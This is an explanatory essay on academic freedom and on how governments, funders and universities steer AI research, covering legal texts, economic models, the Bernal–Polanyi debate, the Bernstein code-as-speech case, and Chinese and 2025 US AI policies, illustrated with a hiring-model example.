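The software company can order its engineers to build version A, but a university cannot normally tell the screening group's professor which model to train. Academic freedom lets scholars choose their questions and methods and publish their results without improper outside control. It protects the group if a sponsor wants to hide the gap between men and women, but also if the group itself publishes version A and ignores the gap. Decision makers who want to steer university research therefore have to justify both their aim and their right to impose it.

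### Where academic freedom is written down

Callender's *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* divides the freedom to do research into four choices: what to study, how to study it, what to conclude and whether to publish. None of these freedoms is absolute. An ethics committee can forbid a method, for example, and nobody owes a researcher a grant that she failed to win in open competition.

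The classic American text is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they do their other academic work. Tenure protects this freedom. After a trial period of at most seven years, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or in a financial emergency, and she can answer the charges at a hearing. A tenured professor can therefore refuse a dean's request to drop a topic, but her doctoral student has no such security. The statement takes effect mainly through universities' contracts and rules, since it is not a law. The US Constitution adds some protection at public universities.

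Under *Article 13* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is legally binding, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". This freedom can be limited in the same ways as freedom of expression, and the article binds national governments only when they apply EU law. Enforcement can also be slow. *Academic freedom in Europe* recounts how Hungary drove out the Central European University and how the dispute led the EU's highest court to consider Article 13. The court ruled against Hungary in 2020, but by then the university had moved its main teaching to Vienna. The European Parliament has asked for stronger rules, according to the Global Campus of Human Rights, but the EU has limited power to make them.

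UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in November 2017, covers all researchers, whoever employs them. They should help define the aims of their programmes and speak openly about a project's ethical value. They should also be able to withdraw from work that undermines human welfare or rights. Employers should keep limits on publication to a minimum, put them in writing and explain how to appeal.

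### Why company researchers have less protection

The AAUP statement covers researchers at academic institutions and justifies their freedom on the grounds that those institutions exist to serve the common good. The public can rely on a professor's judgement about hiring software only if nobody can dismiss her for reaching a conclusion they dislike. A company, by contrast, hires researchers to serve its business, and it usually owns the results and bears the losses. The US Constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government but leaves private employers largely free to control what their staff publish.

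UNESCO asks governments to urge private employers to follow its principles, but these are a recommendation, so an engineer cannot enforce them in court. If they had been enforceable, Google could still have withheld Timnit Gebru's paper on language models, but only under a narrow written rule and with an appeal procedure.

Academic freedom is therefore a serious objection to some measures aimed at universities, but a weak one to most safety rules for AI companies. An executive who cites freedom of research to oppose a testing requirement is mostly defending the company's freedom to do business, since its researchers can't freely choose their projects anyway. The difference between universities and companies is especially important in AI because companies released all but a few of the notable models of 2025.

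### What scientists give up for freedom

Some researchers accept lower salaries in exchange for more freedom. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers to biologists with doctorates. He compared different offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would skew a comparison between people. Offers that let a scientist take part in open science, for instance by publishing, generally came with lower pay.

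Suppose one company offers a biologist €100,000 a year and forbids her to publish, while another offers €85,000 and lets her publish. If she takes the second job and the two are otherwise alike, the freedom to publish is worth at least €15,000 a year to her. Similarly, a researcher who dislikes clearing her papers with a sponsor will want a larger grant or go elsewhere. Stern studied a small group in one field, and the pay cut scientists accept for this freedom may be different in AI, where companies have offered researchers far higher salaries than universities can.

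Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built on this idea in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008). In their model, an idea has to pass through several steps before it becomes a product. A university lets the scientist follow her own interests, which may lead her away from the next step. A company can order her to take it, but has to pay her extra for giving up control. Company control is better when

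p × V > z,

where p is the chance that she completes the step if she works on it, V is the value of having completed it, and z is the extra pay she needs to do work she would not have chosen.

Take an idea that is three steps from a product worth €16 million. Each step has a 25% chance of success, and z is €500,000. If one leaves out salaries, an attempt at the last step is worth

0.25 × €16 million = €4 million,

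so a company should direct it. An attempt at the middle step is worth a quarter of that, or €1 million, which still exceeds z. An attempt at the first step is worth only €250,000, so it is better to leave the scientist free and pay her less. Early research belongs in universities on this account even if a company could own every result, because controlling it costs more than it gains.

The model is helpful for steering AI, but it needs a large correction because V is what the product is worth to whoever controls the work. The software company's V does not include the losses of applicants whom version A wrongly rejects, so company control would focus the research efficiently on the wrong design. A public funder that counted those losses could apply the same result by setting a fairness target for a recruitment tool that is close to use, where the payoff from direction is large, and leaving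 basic research on learning methods alone.

### Bernal and Polanyi

The argument over directing science is older than AI. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, asked what science was for in a 1938 essay, *The Social Function of Science*, which he expanded into a book a year later. He argued that science could provide the means to meet people's material needs, but that poor organisation, war and private profit prevented this. He wanted society to plan research around its needs, with scientists helping to draw up the plans. The Spectator (1939) called four fifths of his criticisms "just and informed" but said he had too much faith in organisation, because some of science's failings come from the people in it.

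Fehér writes in *Science and Liberalism* that the book prompted Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist in Manchester, to enter a long debate with Bernal and his allies. Polanyi had visited the Soviet Union in 1935. Hartl (2012) recounts in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* that the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi that the ultimate aim of science was to serve practical needs and that pursuing truth for its own sake was futile.

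Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, hardly any of those pieces will fit together. The helpers do much better around one table, where each sees every new piece go in and looks for the next one that fits. If a director told them what to do, the group could use only what one person noticed. Scientists likewise read one another's results and choose the problems they are best placed to solve. Polanyi thought a central planner would replace thousands of such judgements with a much less informed one.

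Polanyi also thought the benefits of research were too unpredictable to plan for. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bombs exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi's other main case was an attempt to find gaps in British research. In 1945 the committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. After a year its council singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, but universities seem to have ignored them. One was for a school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi held a chair in a neighbouring subject but never heard of the proposal through his university.

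These cases support less than Polanyi claimed. The Royal Society's list came with no money, so its failure shows little about funded plans. The NIH's targeted grants did redirect biomedical research for a few years. Nobody could have planned relativity in order to build a bomb, but once physicists knew a bomb might be possible, the American government built one through a tightly directed programme. Polanyi also expressly excluded from his argument research in industrial and government laboratories, where much of today's AI comes from.

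Bernal's position has a more dangerous weakness, because it depends on planners who know what society needs and accept correction when they are wrong. The Soviet authorities backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and his opponents lost their posts and in some cases their lives. Polanyi cites the long suppression of genetics as an example of the harm a state can do to science.

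Polanyi's argument is strongest for open-ended research, such as a new theory of how models learn. The screening project, by contrast, has a known use before anyone writes code. Polanyi's standards for good science are plausibility, scientific value and originality. Harm to a rejected applicant does not affect any of these, so a field that followed them perfectly could still produce version A.

### How far each measure restricts choice

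Baum sorted measures by whether they work from outside or through researchers' own motives. Academic freedom depends more on how many of Callender's four choices a measure leaves open. The table orders measures from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | Example | What the screening group can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | A colleague argues for version B | Everything, including ignoring her |
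| Requiring disclosure | A journal asks for the gap between men and women | Build and publish version A, with the gap stated |
| Attaching conditions to money | A funder pays only for models with a gap below 10 points | Build version A with other money |
| Forbidding a topic or publication | A law bans publishing models above that gap | Choose another design or keep version A private |

Persuasion can do harm when the person doing it controls someone's career. A doctoral student may agree with her head of department about fairness because he will write her reference. This is a good reason to keep advocacy out of appointments and promotions, but not to ban it, because researchers who aren't allowed to criticise a design have lost some of their own academic freedom.

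Disclosure rules can force researchers to express opinions they don't hold. In May 2024, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped asking job applicants to write about their commitment to diversity, and its president said that compelled statements impinge on free expression. An AI conference that required researchers to declare support for equal shortlisting rates would deserve the same criticism. Requiring them to report the actual rates is much easier to defend, since a researcher who thinks the gap is acceptable can report it and say why.

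Defenders of funding conditions can point out that a scholar's right to choose a topic doesn't oblige anybody to pay for the research. But Callender notes that most research at a modern university depends on outside funding. If one agency provides nearly all of it, the agency's conditions work almost like a ban. The danger is smaller when several independent funders support a field. If each of four funders had a 50% chance of refusing to support work on discrimination, and they decided separately, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. A new government that controlled all four, however, could make them refuse together.

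American law also limits what a funder may demand. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring organisations that received certain federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to dictate what views recipients express outside it. By that reasoning, an agency could choose to fund only version B, but could not make the professor endorse its definition of fairness in her other papers.

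Academic freedom can also be an argument for refusing money. When the University of California considered banning research funds from tobacco companies, opponents said a ban would violate academic freedom, while supporters said the funding itself violated it. In 2007 the faculty's council voted against the ban, 43 to 4. Callender supports allowing such bans, at least against industries that have used research to mislead the public. He cites evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry even when they contain no misconduct, so ordinary peer review does not catch the bias. An AI company could influence a field in the same way without altering any results, by generously funding research on faults that are not its own.

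A ban needs the strongest justification because it also stops people who study a danger in order to prevent it. A law against publishing discriminatory hiring models could keep the screening group from showing how such models fail. A ban is easier to defend when publication would give others the means to cause severe harm, such as detailed weapon instructions, and no milder measure would work. Version A doesn't meet that test because regulators can control employers' use of it.

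### Can the US government license code?

The best-known American case on forbidding publication concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence to publish the code internationally. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 by two votes to one. The court treated source code, the form of a program that people can read, as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. A licence that someone needs before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The export rules instead gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for the whole process and offered no meaningful court review.

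The court withdrew the ruling later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite it as settling that code is speech. The government then relaxed its rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. A third appeals court accepted in 2001 that code is speech but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

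These decisions would probably give strong protection to a paper about version A and considerable protection to its readable training code. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a harder case because nobody can read an idea in them. Billions of them together make a working system, so a court might treat them more like a machine than an essay. The government has so far been cautious about restricting them. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of some advanced model weights but exempted those anybody could download, and the next administration announced in May that it would drop the rule.

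A licensing law would be more likely to be upheld if it covered only a precisely described danger, made officials decide within days and sent disputed cases quickly to a judge. It would still have to deal with people who downloaded the model before the government acted. The constitutional limit binds only public authorities, so a conference or a company can refuse to publish version A without asking a court.

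### The same tools in other hands

A tool for promoting beneficial AI can serve whoever defines "beneficial". Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this point about alignment methods in *Position*. Developers can train a model to refuse to explain how to make bombs, and they can use the same training to make it refuse to answer questions about a massacre.

China's measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the country's internet regulator expects companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

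The measures also require developers to prevent discrimination, including by sex, when they design algorithms and choose training data. The screening company could therefore have to choose version B under the same rules that stop a chatbot from criticising the party. The rules exempt research that does not lead to a public service, but a laboratory that hopes to release its model has good reason to prepare for them.

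A new government can quickly change the definition of beneficial AI, as happened in the United States in 2025. On his first day in office that January, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Three days later, he issued his own order, which made American dominance in AI the goal and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had sent new instructions to the research partners of its AI Safety Institute. The instructions dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of partners and prioritized reducing ideological bias.

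In April, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced new funding priorities, and over the next few weeks it ended well over a thousand existing grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Most were outside AI, but a group studying discrimination in hiring software would have had good reason to worry. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risks. The government dropped the fairness part of the safety agenda but kept another part, since the same plan called for more research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

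The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" appeared on the same day as the plan. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, and it lists "unconscious bias" among that ideology's concepts.

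| Tool | One aim | An opposing aim |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities for public research | Fair and trustworthy AI, before 2025 | American dominance and less "ideological bias", from 2025 |
| Rules for federal agencies' own AI | A 2024 rule to check for discrimination | The 2025 order against "woke AI" |
| Training a model to refuse | Instructions for weapons | Criticism of a ruling party |

Supporters of the American changes argue that voters elected a president who had promised them, and that taxpayers need not fund research they consider political. They also say that the earlier priorities were political, and that developers had let political aims override accuracy. The order's example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings. This was a fault, and a buyer may reasonably refuse a product with it.

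Critics reply that a government takes a side when it lists the ideas it considers ideological, even though it calls itself neutral. They also expect the order to affect AI models used outside the federal government, because a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. Ending a grant halfway is harsher than refusing a new one, because it wastes work the public has already paid for and leaves students without a salary.

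The resemblance to China has limits. An American company can criticise the order, challenge it in court, and turn down federal contracts while still selling any lawful model. A Chinese company that ignores the required values cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. But an American laboratory that depends on federal grants is less free to refuse than a company with millions of customers.

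### Who has the right to define "beneficial"?

Ball and Hackemann propose that aligning a model counts as misuse when it violates recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no say. The first criterion identifies the clearest cases of censorship. The second would also cover much ordinary business practice, since nearly every company sets its model's behaviour without asking users. Neither criterion settles whether equal shortlisting rates or equal error rates are the fairer aim for a screening model.

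An elected government has a good claim to set priorities for public money, because voters can remove it, but it has no comparable claim to decide what the research finds. In Callender's terms, a funder may favour a topic but should leave the method, conclusions and publication to scholars, within ordinary ethical limits. An agency could decline to fund research on discrimination without violating academic freedom in the strict sense, though that might be a bad choice. It would clearly violate academic freedom if it funded the screening group and then asked it not to report the gap.

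Decision makers can also test a rule by imagining an opponent enforcing it. A university head who wants to block research that "harms society" should ask whether she would trust a successor with different politics to apply that phrase. A rule against releasing personal data without consent passes fairly easily, because its meaning doesn't depend much on who enforces it.

Peer control is the traditional safeguard, since other researchers can recognise a weak method or a political demand presented as a scientific one. A US executive order of August 2025 reduced their influence by having senior appointees review new grants and making peer reviewers' recommendations only advisory. Peers are much less suited to deciding what benefits society, because they share interests and rarely include the people a system will affect. UNESCO recommends independent ethics committees whose members come from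 several disciplines and have differing outlooks. For the screening project, such a committee could include an employment lawyer and someone who has recently looked for work.

Public consultation can bring in those outside views. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own rules. The company trained one model on each set, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests while performing about as well in language and mathematics. Consultation can therefore change research as well as produce reports. But Anthropic chose whom to ask, helped to turn the votes into rules and decided what to do with the model afterwards. Majority votes can also overlook the people most at risk, who are often a minority.

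When the NSF ended research grants in 2025, it told the researchers that its decision was final. Some went to court, and a federal judge in California ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, partly because form letters had not explained why each grant had to end. In August 2025 the Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder. In a case about health research, it held by five votes to four that challenges to the terminations themselves probably belonged in a separate court that hears financial claims against the government.

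A researcher who wins money there two years later may have lost her team and data by then. An agency could prevent this by giving specific reasons, continuing to pay for a few months and letting someone outside its leadership hear the appeal. If it then ended the screening group's grant, the doctoral student would at least have time to finish testing version B.
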